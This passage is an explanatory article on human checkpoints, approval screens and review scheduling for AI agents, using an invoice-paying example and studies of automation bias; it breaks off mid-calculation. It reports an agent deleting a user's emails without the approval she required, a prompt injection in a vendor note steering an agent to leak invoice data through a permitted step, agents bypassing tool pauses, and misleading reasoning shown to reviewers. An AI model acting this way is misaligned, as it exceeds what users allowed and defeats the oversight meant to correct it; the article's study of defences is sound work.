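# Checkpoints and Inserted Friction in the Human Supervision of AI Agents

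## What are checkpoints and inserted friction, and why are they used with AI agents?

A checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent stops work, or the surrounding software keeps its work from taking effect, until a person has reviewed it. Inserted friction is effort or delay that designers add on purpose so that the reviewer thinks before approving. Both are used because agents can now carry out long tasks by themselves, and people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop looking closely after a while. Psychologists described this problem decades ago in industrial control rooms and on flight decks, and banks and hospitals have long experience of making people stop and verify.

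### From single answers to chains of actions

There is no consensus on what counts as an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies that deploy such systems. But the usual definitions overlap. An agent plans, makes decisions and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal that a user has set, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Newer agents run on a language model. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it has finished or needs something from a person.

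An AI agent acts through tool calls. A language model by itself only produces text. In a tool call, that text is a structured request that names a tool (such as a database, an email account or a payment service) and gives details such as a recipient and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Some tools only read information, while others change something in the world. Because the software is separate from the model, it can also hold the request and show it to a person before carrying it out.

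A wholesaler might use an AI agent to process two hundred supplier invoices a day. The agent opens each emailed invoice, finds the matching purchase order, and compares quantities and prices. It corrects the company's records where they are out of date (a part delivery, a new address, a new bank account) and sends the payment.

An accounts clerk could step in at several points. She could approve the agent's plan in the morning, before it acts. She could confirm every change to a supplier's bank details, or every payment, or only payments above €10,000. The agent could stop when an invoice matches no order. Or she could review all the day's payments in the evening, before the bank releases them. IMDA sorts such arrangements into four levels of human involvement. At the first and tightest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such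 as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, it needs approval only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

Supervising an agent is harder than checking a single answer. A clerk who asks a chatbot whether an invoice matches an order can check the reply against the two documents before anything happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to follow many intermediate steps, which arrive faster than anyone can properly review them, and that some of those steps may already have deleted files or spent money. The agent's own account of its work can also be wrong.

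The evidence may not even be in the step under review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and has been told to send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Some steps later, the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule. The wholesaler's clerk faces the same problem. A payment to a supplier she has known for years looks fine on its own, even if the agent changed that supplier's bank account an hour ago because of a forged email.

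### Three purposes of a pause

A company may want a pause to authorise an action, to catch an error, or to keep the reviewer informed and their skills in practice. People tend to call all of these "human in the loop", but a pause that serves one purpose can fail another.

Authorisation establishes who agreed to an action. If company rules require the finance manager's consent for large payments, her click on "approve" supplies it, even if she looked at the screen for only two seconds. This is valuable for accountability because everyone knows whom to ask afterwards.

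It does nothing about the duplicate invoice in the batch, which the manager can catch only by examining the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how often people approve work without examining it well enough to find its defects. The researchers gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, and everyone had been warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants handed off their work when they were satisfied with it, but they had resolved the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five, so they usually believed they had checked the work they approved.

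Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between perceived oversight (how careful people believe they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). A log of approvals does not record any of these very well.

Keeping the reviewer informed and in practice takes longer, and it is the goal companies most easily forget. Suppose the clerk matches ten randomly chosen invoices a day by hand. She will probably find few errors, since most invoices are fine, but she will still know what each supplier normally charges and what its genuine invoices look like. Conversely, a screen that highlights the one suspicious line may be excellent for catching that error but teach her nothing about the rest of the accounts.

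### When a person comes in, and how hard the review is

A checkpoint determines when a person gets involved, and friction determines how much work that person must then do. Mitchell and colleagues make roughly this distinction in their list of remedies. They separate "decision design", which covers what needs sign-off, when, and how much is approved at once, from "strategic friction", which makes the user think before or alongside the agent's work.

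The number of checkpoints and the amount of friction can vary independently. The wholesaler could put a checkpoint before every payment and require only a click, which would create two hundred checkpoints a day with almost no friction. Or it could have a single high-friction checkpoint in the evening, where the clerk must enter the amount she thinks the company owes on each of the five largest invoices before she sees the agent's figures. Mitchell and colleagues class a step like this as pre-commitment. It is meant to stop the clerk from using the agent's answer as the starting point for her own.

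Checkpoints and inserted friction sometimes overlap. Mitchell and colleagues classify "action gating", in which the agent cannot proceed down a consequential path without explicit verification, as friction, though it is plainly a checkpoint as well. "Friction" can also mean a nuisance that nobody designed, as when Anthropic writes that repeated approval prompts become a source of friction and that users sometimes tune them out. Friction counts as inserted friction only if it makes people put effort into judging the work. Two hundred prompts a day can be very annoying without doing that, and the likely result is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests.

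### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry, attributes it to people over-trusting a system because it has performed reliably in the past. It produces two kinds of error. A clerk makes an error of omission if she misses a duplicate invoice because the agent failed to flag it. She makes an error of commission if she approves a payment the agent proposed even though the order on her desk shows a different sum.

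Complacency is a closely related failure, in which a person monitors an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it appears when people have other tasks competing for their attention, as most office workers do. The review also found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, which suggests that hiring skilled people won't solve the problem. It found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

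Situation awareness means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what is likely to happen next. For the clerk, it would include knowing that a supplier changed its bank account this morning and that a large payment to it is due tonight. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness bore very little relation to objective measures of it. Asking reviewers how aware they feel is therefore a weak test of their awareness.

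A better measure is the catch rate, the share of actual errors reaching a checkpoint that the reviewer stops. Hossain and colleagues measured something close to it by having 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, with a different style of approval screen for each group of 20. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, a catch rate of 45%. Those who saw the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a plain statement of the combined effect approved 29 of 120, a catch rate of about 76%. But half of all the requests in the study were unsafe, a larger share than any reviewer meets at work. Rare errors are harder to stay alert for, so people may well catch a smaller share of them on the job.

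A catch rate should also be reported with the rate of wrongly refused requests, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In the same study, people wrongly refused 10 of 120 legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 17 of 120 with the fuller screen. The catch rate covers only errors that reach a checkpoint, so it leaves out mistakes such as the agent corrupting a supplier's record at a step nobody reviews.

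### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why supervision decays is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

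Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an experienced operator may lose it after years of watching a machine. He also needs more skill than average, because he takes over when something has already gone wrong. He needs knowledge of the plant as well, which people acquire by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Finally, the operator needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

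Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing them. A deeper problem is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". These problems lead to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

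In the retrospective *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017), a former US accident investigator, judged that decades of research and accident inquiries had not settled the problems Bainbridge raised. Endsley condenses much of that research into an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what matters and be able to take over.

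Time pressure is less of a problem for a clerk supervising an agent that pays invoices than it was for Bainbridge's operators. They had to work out what was wrong while the process kept running, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when nobody was hurrying them. A checkpoint stops the process, so the clerk can take half an hour to read the correspondence before she approves a payment, provided her employer lets her. The problem of lost skill is almost unchanged. If the agent handles every easy invoice, she sees only the strange ones, and after two years she may no longer know what a normal one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents itself weakens the abilities that oversight needs.

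Language models may also add a difficulty that the plants Bainbridge described did not have, because they can give fluent, suitably hedged explanations of their output. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth suspects that such explanations make the reviewer feel that a careful second supervisor is already checking the work, and so invite her to relax. He concedes that old instruments misled people too. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed a valve closed when it was stuck open, but a gauge could not produce an explanation of its reading.

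One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, much as the clerk matches ten invoices by hand. Bainbridge also suggested that the display that is easiest to take in may not be the best one, because people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. Some effort in a review might therefore be worth keeping for what the reviewer learns from it, even if the reviewer would catch the same errors with an easier display.

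### What a pause costs

Every pause uses up some of the time that automation saves. Suppose matching and paying an invoice by hand takes six minutes, so that two hundred invoices take twenty hours. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds per decision with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fuller screen. At those speeds, the clerk would spend about 54 or 111 minutes a day on approvals. The company would still keep most of the time saved, and the extra hour may be worthwhile if it stops one fraudulent transfer. But if she spends five minutes properly rechecking each invoice, the reviews take nearly seventeen hours, and the agent saves only a little over three.

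Thorough checking does seem to take about that long. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so it overstates the extra time spent checking.

Checkpoints also delay the agent's work. If it stops at noon to wait for a clerk who is at lunch, the invoices wait until she is back. Anthropic says that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask risks misreading what its user wanted. IMDA, writing for the companies that pay the reviewers, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

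More review also doesn't always improve safety. Hallsworth describes two opposite strains on human reviewers. Having too much to verify exhausts them, and having too little to do makes them less alert. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. The same clerk can experience both strains in one day if she reviews difficult invoices all morning and routine ones all afternoon. An extra approval prompt might make her more alert in the afternoon, but in the morning it would only add to her workload.

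## How does an agent pause for a person?

An agent can pause because ordinary software, not the language model, carries out its tool calls. The main toolkits for building agents now include components for adding a checkpoint between the model's request and the action.

### One pause, step by step

Suppose the wholesaler's agent asks to pay €14,200 to a packaging supplier. The software first compares the request with a set of rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an order for these rules, called an "Approval Gate". Deny rules come first and override all others, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews whatever is left. The wholesaler might deny payments to any country where it has no suppliers, allow payments under €500 to suppliers it has paid before, and send the rest to the clerk. A €300 payment to a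 familiar supplier's new account in one of the denied countries would match both rules, and the software would block it because the deny rule comes first. Requests that nobody anticipated when writing the rules would go to the clerk.

A rule can cover a whole tool or depend on the details of each request. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for programmers, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a short function that checks each call. The sample code in the Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* holds any email with "refund" in its subject line for approval. The code is only a demonstration, but it shows how easily a rule can miss a relevant email, since one headed "Your money back" would go out unreviewed.

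Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, advises against relying on a language model to judge the risk of a request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request could be manipulated into marking it low-risk. AWS recommends that fixed code make the final decision, with a model's opinion as an optional addition.

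Ordinary users set such rules from a menu. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. At the first level, ChatGPT asks even before reading. At the low-risk level, ChatGPT may ask about a riskier action or refuse it, so the user does not always get the chance to approve it.

If the rules send the payment to the clerk, the tool call does not run. According to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the run stops at the end of that turn and returns a list of everything awaiting approval, including requests from any other agents the main one has called. The program can then save the run's state, including the pending requests and any approvals already given, to a file or database and shut down. LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, does much the same through its "interrupt"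 function, which a developer can place at any point in the agent's code or inside a tool.

Saving the agent's state lets a run wait for a reviewer all weekend, even after the program stops. On AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, a program that keeps running while it waits can stop responding to the service's health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes. Saving the state also leaves a copy of the agent's working data in storage, so OpenAI warns developers against accidentally including secrets.

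The clerk now sees the request. She can approve it, or reject it with a reason ("we paid this in May"), which the software passes back to the model so it can try something else. Some systems also let her change the request or answer a question. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares two versions of this step, using an agent that books holidays for employees. With "user confirmation", the employee sees the proposed leave and two buttons, Confirm and Reject. With "return of control", the agent hands the request back to the company's application, which can show an editable form. An employee who notices that her leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date before the application books the leave.

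Editing can introduce mistakes after the agent has made its checks. In AWS's example, the agent checks a three-day request against a five-day balance before it shows the form. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, that check is out of date, and only the booking system can reject the request. The wholesaler would likewise need to rerun its payment rules on any amount the clerk has changed.

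Finally, the software loads the saved state, attaches the decision and continues the run. In OpenAI's toolkit, an approval covers one specific call unless the reviewer chooses to approve always, which lets the agent use the same tool for the rest of the run without asking again. If the clerk chose that option for one payment, it would approve every later payment in the batch too. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work, but wants each one limited to a specific command, resource or form of request, and revocable by the company.

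### While the run waits

LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the developer arranges otherwise. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking does the wholesaler little harm, because the supplier is just paid a day late. It is less obviously safe when delay could cause harm, for example if an agent needs approval to lock a hacked account at three in the morning and the only reviewer is asleep.

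The facts may change during a long wait. If the agent asks on Friday afternoon and the clerk approves on Monday, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand in between, or the supplier may have sent a credit note. LangChain tells developers to re-read outside information such as prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the agent acts. If the new information alters the payment, the clerk should see it again, because she approved only the old version. For companies that handle approvals in a separate system, LangChain likewise says that a changed request needs a new job there and that the agent should not rewrite the one already submitted.

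The agent's own program may have changed too. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with each paused run, so that the run can resume with the code that started it.

More surprisingly, the agent can pay twice. LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps called nodes, and after a pause it restarts the current node from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If a node sends the payment and then pauses to ask the clerk which ledger account to use, it sends the payment again when she answers. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

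A retry can still repeat the payment if the program crashes after the bank accepts it but before the node finishes. To prevent this, the action should be idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Marking an invoice "paid" is idempotent, while subtracting €14,200 from a balance is not. Payment systems make requests idempotent by attaching a unique key to each one. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* has merchants test that a repeated request with the same key returns the original result, and that the same key with different details produces an error. An agent can retry safely only if it reuses the key.

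### Asking the model to wait

All of this happens in software outside the model. Many users do something simpler and tell the agent in plain words to check with them first.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her much larger main inbox it began deleting emails without her approval. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

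Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter version. The large inbox triggered compaction, and the shorter version left out the instruction to wait. TechBriefly and Çıtak report that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes the agent as attempting to delete them.

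An instruction in a prompt is only part of the text that shapes the model's output. The software may drop it, as it did here, or a malicious email may contradict it. A pause built into the software works even if the instruction is lost. OpenAI's developer guide explains that the model can still decide that an action is needed, but the run stops until someone approves or rejects it. If OpenClaw could have deleted mail only through a tool with such a pause, Yue's emails would have stayed in place until someone approved the deletion, even with her instruction gone.

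Software pauses can also fail. An agent can get around a pause on its "delete email" tool if it can also delete email by typing commands. LangGraph's interrupt works by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use to report errors. Programmers often write code that catches every error and carries on, and this code also catches the pause, so the request never reaches the reviewer. But a developer can find this fault by testing the checkpoint once, whereas a prompt may work for weeks before it fails.

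Yue's run to her computer also shows why the stop button belongs outside the agent. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety from an international meeting in May 2026, calls for shutdown and override controls that work independently of the agent's reasoning. It also calls for operators to be able to reverse an agent's actions, since stopping a deletion halfway does not restore the emails already deleted.

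### What the approval screen should show

The toolkits give the reviewer very little to look at. OpenAI's sample program prints the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments (the details of the request), then asks for yes or no. Bedrock's user confirmation provides the function's name and its values. The developer has to add anything else.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* asks for a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and a history of the run. The reasoning may be misleading. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research suggesting that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match how it reached its answer, and Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. An agent can also mislead the reviewer without intending to, for example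 by repeating a false claim from a forged email that a supplier has changed banks.

So the screen needs evidence that did not pass through the agent. For the packaging payment, it might look like this:

| What the clerk needs | What the screen shows | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay €14,200 to the account ending 4471, for invoice 2093 | The held tool call |
| Reach | This payment only | The approval settings |
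| Whether she can undo it | The bank can recall it until 17:00 today | The bank's terms |
| Independent evidence | The order was for €12,400, and the supplier's account number changed at 09:12 today | The purchasing system and its change log |

The last row gives her two reasons to call, and the agent's summary might have mentioned neither. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate was higher with the fuller screen, which supports this kind of design. More material is not always better, though, because a reviewer could easily miss a changed account number in forty pages of logs. AWS suggests putting the key facts first and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it.

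Users can easily overlook how far an approval extends. Since December 2026, dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, can sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A user who approves "Sign in to this shop?" may therefore give the dot access for much longer than the question suggests.

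Dots have tighter rules for spending money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, and the agent never sees the actual card details. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the buyer reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a method such as a fingerprint or Face ID. This is good evidence of who approved the purchase, but it doesn't show that the buyer noticed any mistakes in the order, such as a wrong shoe size.

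### Where in the task the pause comes

The approval prompt discussed so far stops one action just before it happens. It is precise, because the clerk sees the real amount and account, but it doesn't show the steps that led to the action. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the agent that copied raw invoice rows into an innocent-looking file would pass a prompt that showed only the final email.

A plan review comes before the agent acts, when changing course takes almost no effort. It suits agents that Huang and Zhou call "Plan-and-Execute", which produce a written plan because one model divides the task into smaller jobs for others to carry out. The clerk can see that the agent intends to update bank details before paying, and tell it not to. But a plan cannot reflect what the agent has not read yet, so a plan to pay every invoice that matches an order may look sound even if one of the invoices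 is forged. Approving a plan also does not make the agent follow it, unless the software checks each action against the plan.

The clerk could instead review a finished batch at a milestone, such as all the day's payments before the bank releases them. She can then notice things she would miss when approving payments one at a time, such as two suppliers sharing a bank account, or a total twice the usual size. But she sees each payment only as one line among two hundred, without the steps that led to it. The review also comes too late to stop actions that have already taken effect, such as emails the agent sent to suppliers earlier that day. Bengio and colleagues mention a partial remedy from Google Cloud, "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions so that an operator can reverse them together.

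Acceptance at the end works best when the agent produces something a person can inspect before anyone uses it, such as a report or a piece of code. The reviewer can test whether the result does its job, which is impossible halfway through. But she learns little about how the agent got there, and an early mistake may run through the whole product. With a finished product in front of her, she also has a strong reason to want it to be fine. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were in roughly this position when they handed off code with hidden defects.

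In another pattern, the agent works while the user watches and pauses when the user stops watching. Bengio and colleagues describe this "watch mode" in Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in 2025. The mode required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Operator also asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. A watching user sees events in order and can step in before a mistake grows. However, she sees only what appears on the screen, at the agent's speed, and the software can detect her presence more easily than her attention.

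Companies can also change the pattern over time. Bengio and colleagues favour graduated autonomy, in which approval requirements relax as an agent proves reliable. AWS's scheme has a useful halfway stage, "notify", where the agent goes ahead and a person hears about it. The wholesaler might begin with a prompt for every payment, move to notifications for regular suppliers after three months without problems, and later review only a sample. OpenAI seems to intend a similar progression for shopping. Steele reports that it eventually wants users to delegate more of the purchase to their agents.

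Relaxing a check also removes some of the reviews that would show whether relaxing it was a mistake. The clerk can report three months without errors only because she was checking, and once she stops, an absence of known errors means much less. A good record also supports relaxing checks only for the same kind of work. Yue's agent had a good record when she connected it to her main inbox, but that record came from an inbox where little was at stake, and the larger inbox triggered a failure that the test had not exposed.

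## When should an agent stop for review?

### The value of a single pause

Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, and a wrong payment costs the company €2,000 on average. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss per payment is 0.5% × €2,000, or €10. A checkpoint prevents only the losses from errors the clerk catches, so if she catches 60% of them, it saves €6 per payment. Each review takes two minutes of her time, which costs about €1, so the company gains €5 per review on average.

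The general rule comes from comparing the cost with and without a pause. Let p be the probability of an error, L the loss it causes, c the catch rate and r the cost of a review. Without a pause, the expected cost of an action is p × L. With a pause, it is r plus the loss from errors that slip through, which is p × L × (1 − c). The pause is cheaper when

p × L × c > r

A low catch rate can cancel the benefit. If the clerk is tired and catches only 5% of errors, the checkpoint saves €0.50 per payment but still costs €1. With these figures, she has to catch at least 10% of errors for the checkpoint to break even.

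A tired clerk who reads less carefully finishes each review faster, but her reviews still have other drawbacks. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents that receive incomplete instructions, lists three that come with asking a person: it interrupts their other work, the task stands still in the meantime, and users lose confidence when there are too many questions.

The rule also leaves out legitimate payments that the clerk refuses by mistake. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the fuller approval screen refused about 14% of legitimate requests. If each mistaken refusal costs the wholesaler €5 to sort out, that adds about €0.70 to the average cost of a review. The clerk then has to catch 17% of errors, instead of 10%, for the pause to break even.

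A company can also use the rule to set a payment limit. If an error loses the whole amount, reviews that catch 60% of errors save more than they cost on payments above about €333. The wholesaler's €500 limit for familiar suppliers would be right if roughly one such payment in 300 were wrong. For the €14,200 payment to the packaging supplier, a review is worth about €43.

### When the agent is unsure what the user wants

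The idea of weighing an interruption against its expected benefit is much older than language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut used the message on the screen to estimate the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

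Horvitz gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If p is now the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = p × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (utility of an unwanted action)

The same formula, with different utilities, gives the value of asking and of doing nothing. The system picks whichever is highest.

Suppose the right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 whatever the answer. If p is the probability that acting is right, acting is worth p and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. The agent should act if p is above 80%, do nothing if it is below 20%, and ask in between. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 60%. For a payment that the bank cannot recall, asking might be worth 0.99, so the agent should pay without asking only if it is more than 99% sure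 that the payment is right.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's approach does not cover a user who fails to answer in time. This matters when the delay itself causes a loss. Suppose the packaging supplier offers a 2% discount for payment by five o'clock, and the clerk has gone home. Waiting for her would lose €284 to gain a review worth €43. The wholesaler would do better to send the request to someone who is still at work.

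A more serious limit is that the agent has to detect its own uncertainty. There is some evidence that agents do this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

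An agent's questions help it find out what the user wants, but an agent that believes a forged email about a new bank account has no reason to ask about it. The wholesaler therefore also needs checkpoints that stop the agent even when it has no doubts.

### Sorting actions by risk

Companies rarely know the error probability of every action, so they sort actions into a few tiers, usually by impact, reversibility and uncertainty. These criteria correspond roughly to the terms of the rule. Impact is the size of the loss, and reversibility determines how much of it the company can recover. Uncertainty is the probability of an error, which IMDA expects to be higher for complex tasks and for agents that choose their own steps.

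IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The last 10% includes security changes, which the agent may not handle at all.

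None of Dayos's questions is about how often the agent is wrong, although the audits could provide an estimate. The top tier also shows that, instead of relying on review, a company can choose not to give the agent a job at all if a mistake would be very serious and a reviewer would probably miss it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds novelty to the usual criteria, since an action the agent has not taken before in the same setting deserves more scrutiny. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent has such a safeguard. If a user has approved a command for fetching documentation and a similar command later appears with a suspicious addition, the system can prompt the user for approval again.

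The guide also recommends approval for every irreversible action, which is simple but too strict by the expected-cost rule. Nobody can recall a thank-you note sent to the wrong supplier, but it does little harm. Conversely, a change to a supplier's bank details moves no money itself and the clerk can reverse it in seconds, but a mistake in it could be very expensive before she notices. If the supplier receives €3,000 a week and complains after four weeks, the wholesaler will have sent €12,000 to the wrong account. With the earlier error and catch rates, reviewing that change is worth €36.

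People also disagree about what is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) and classify 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company should at least have several people sort the same actions before it sets the tiers.

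### Harmless steps that add up

Tiers apply to one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later sends the file. IMDA describes a supply agent that invents a stock figure at one step, which leads to orders at later steps that are far too large or too small. At the wholesaler, forty payments of €450 to one familiar supplier would each pass under the €500 limit but total €18,000.

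Anthropic classified almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This suggests that a company could review every irreversible action without stopping its agents very often. But Claude made these classifications, and it judged each call separately, so the figures don't show how many harmless calls were part of a harmful sequence.

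One remedy is to set limits on totals. The wholesaler could require approval once payments to any supplier pass €2,000 in a day, however small each payment is. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly proposes that, in systems with several agents, the coordinating software can trigger a review when costs accumulate or the overall pattern looks unusual. IMDA suggests comparing an action with normal behaviour, for example by asking for approval if a delivery route is twice as long as the median. These checks catch only the patterns that someone thought to measure, so catching the copied invoice rows would require a separate rule about where confidential data may go.

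### Where to put checks in a long task

The simplest way to schedule reviews during a long task is with a counter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that starts a review of the results after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of work, unless something else triggers it first. The agent does this review itself and passes unresolved questions to the user. A counter is easy to build, but it counts a payment the same as a file search.

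*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates where to place checkpoints instead. The researchers began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most looked at the final result first and, if it was wrong, went back to the beginning and checked each step to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

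Checking more often makes diagnosis and redoing shorter, because fewer steps have piled up since the last check. But each check takes time, even when nothing is wrong. Zhou and colleagues look for the schedule with the lowest expected total. Their formula, in slightly simpler notation, is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P × B(j) + Σ Q(m) × ( D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + B(m − 1) )

where the sum Σ runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The symbols mean the following:

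- T(i, j) is the expected time to finish the task if the user has verified everything up to step i and checks next at step j.
- C(j) is the time the user takes to confirm whether the work is right at step j.
- P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j succeeds, which is the product of their success rates.
- B(j) is the lowest expected time from a verified step j to the end. It is zero after the last step.
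- Q(m) is the probability that step m is the first to go wrong.
- D(m) is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m one at a time.
- F(m) is the time to tell the agent how to fix step m.
- R(m) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- B(m − 1) is the lowest expected time from the last correct step, where the user starts again after an error.

In this recursive formula, the time from one checkpoint depends on the best time from later ones, so the algorithm works backwards. There is always a check after the final step, so the algorithm starts with the time from the second-to-last step and uses each result to calculate the time from the step before, back to the beginning.

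Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task whose steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. They drop F(m) because someone has to fix every error no matter when the checks take place.

From a verified step 4, the only option is to check at step 5. Confirming costs 1. With probability 0.15, step 5 is wrong, and the user inspects it (1), waits for the agent to redo it (1) and is back where they started:

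T(4, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T(4, 5))

Solving for T(4, 5) gives 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53.

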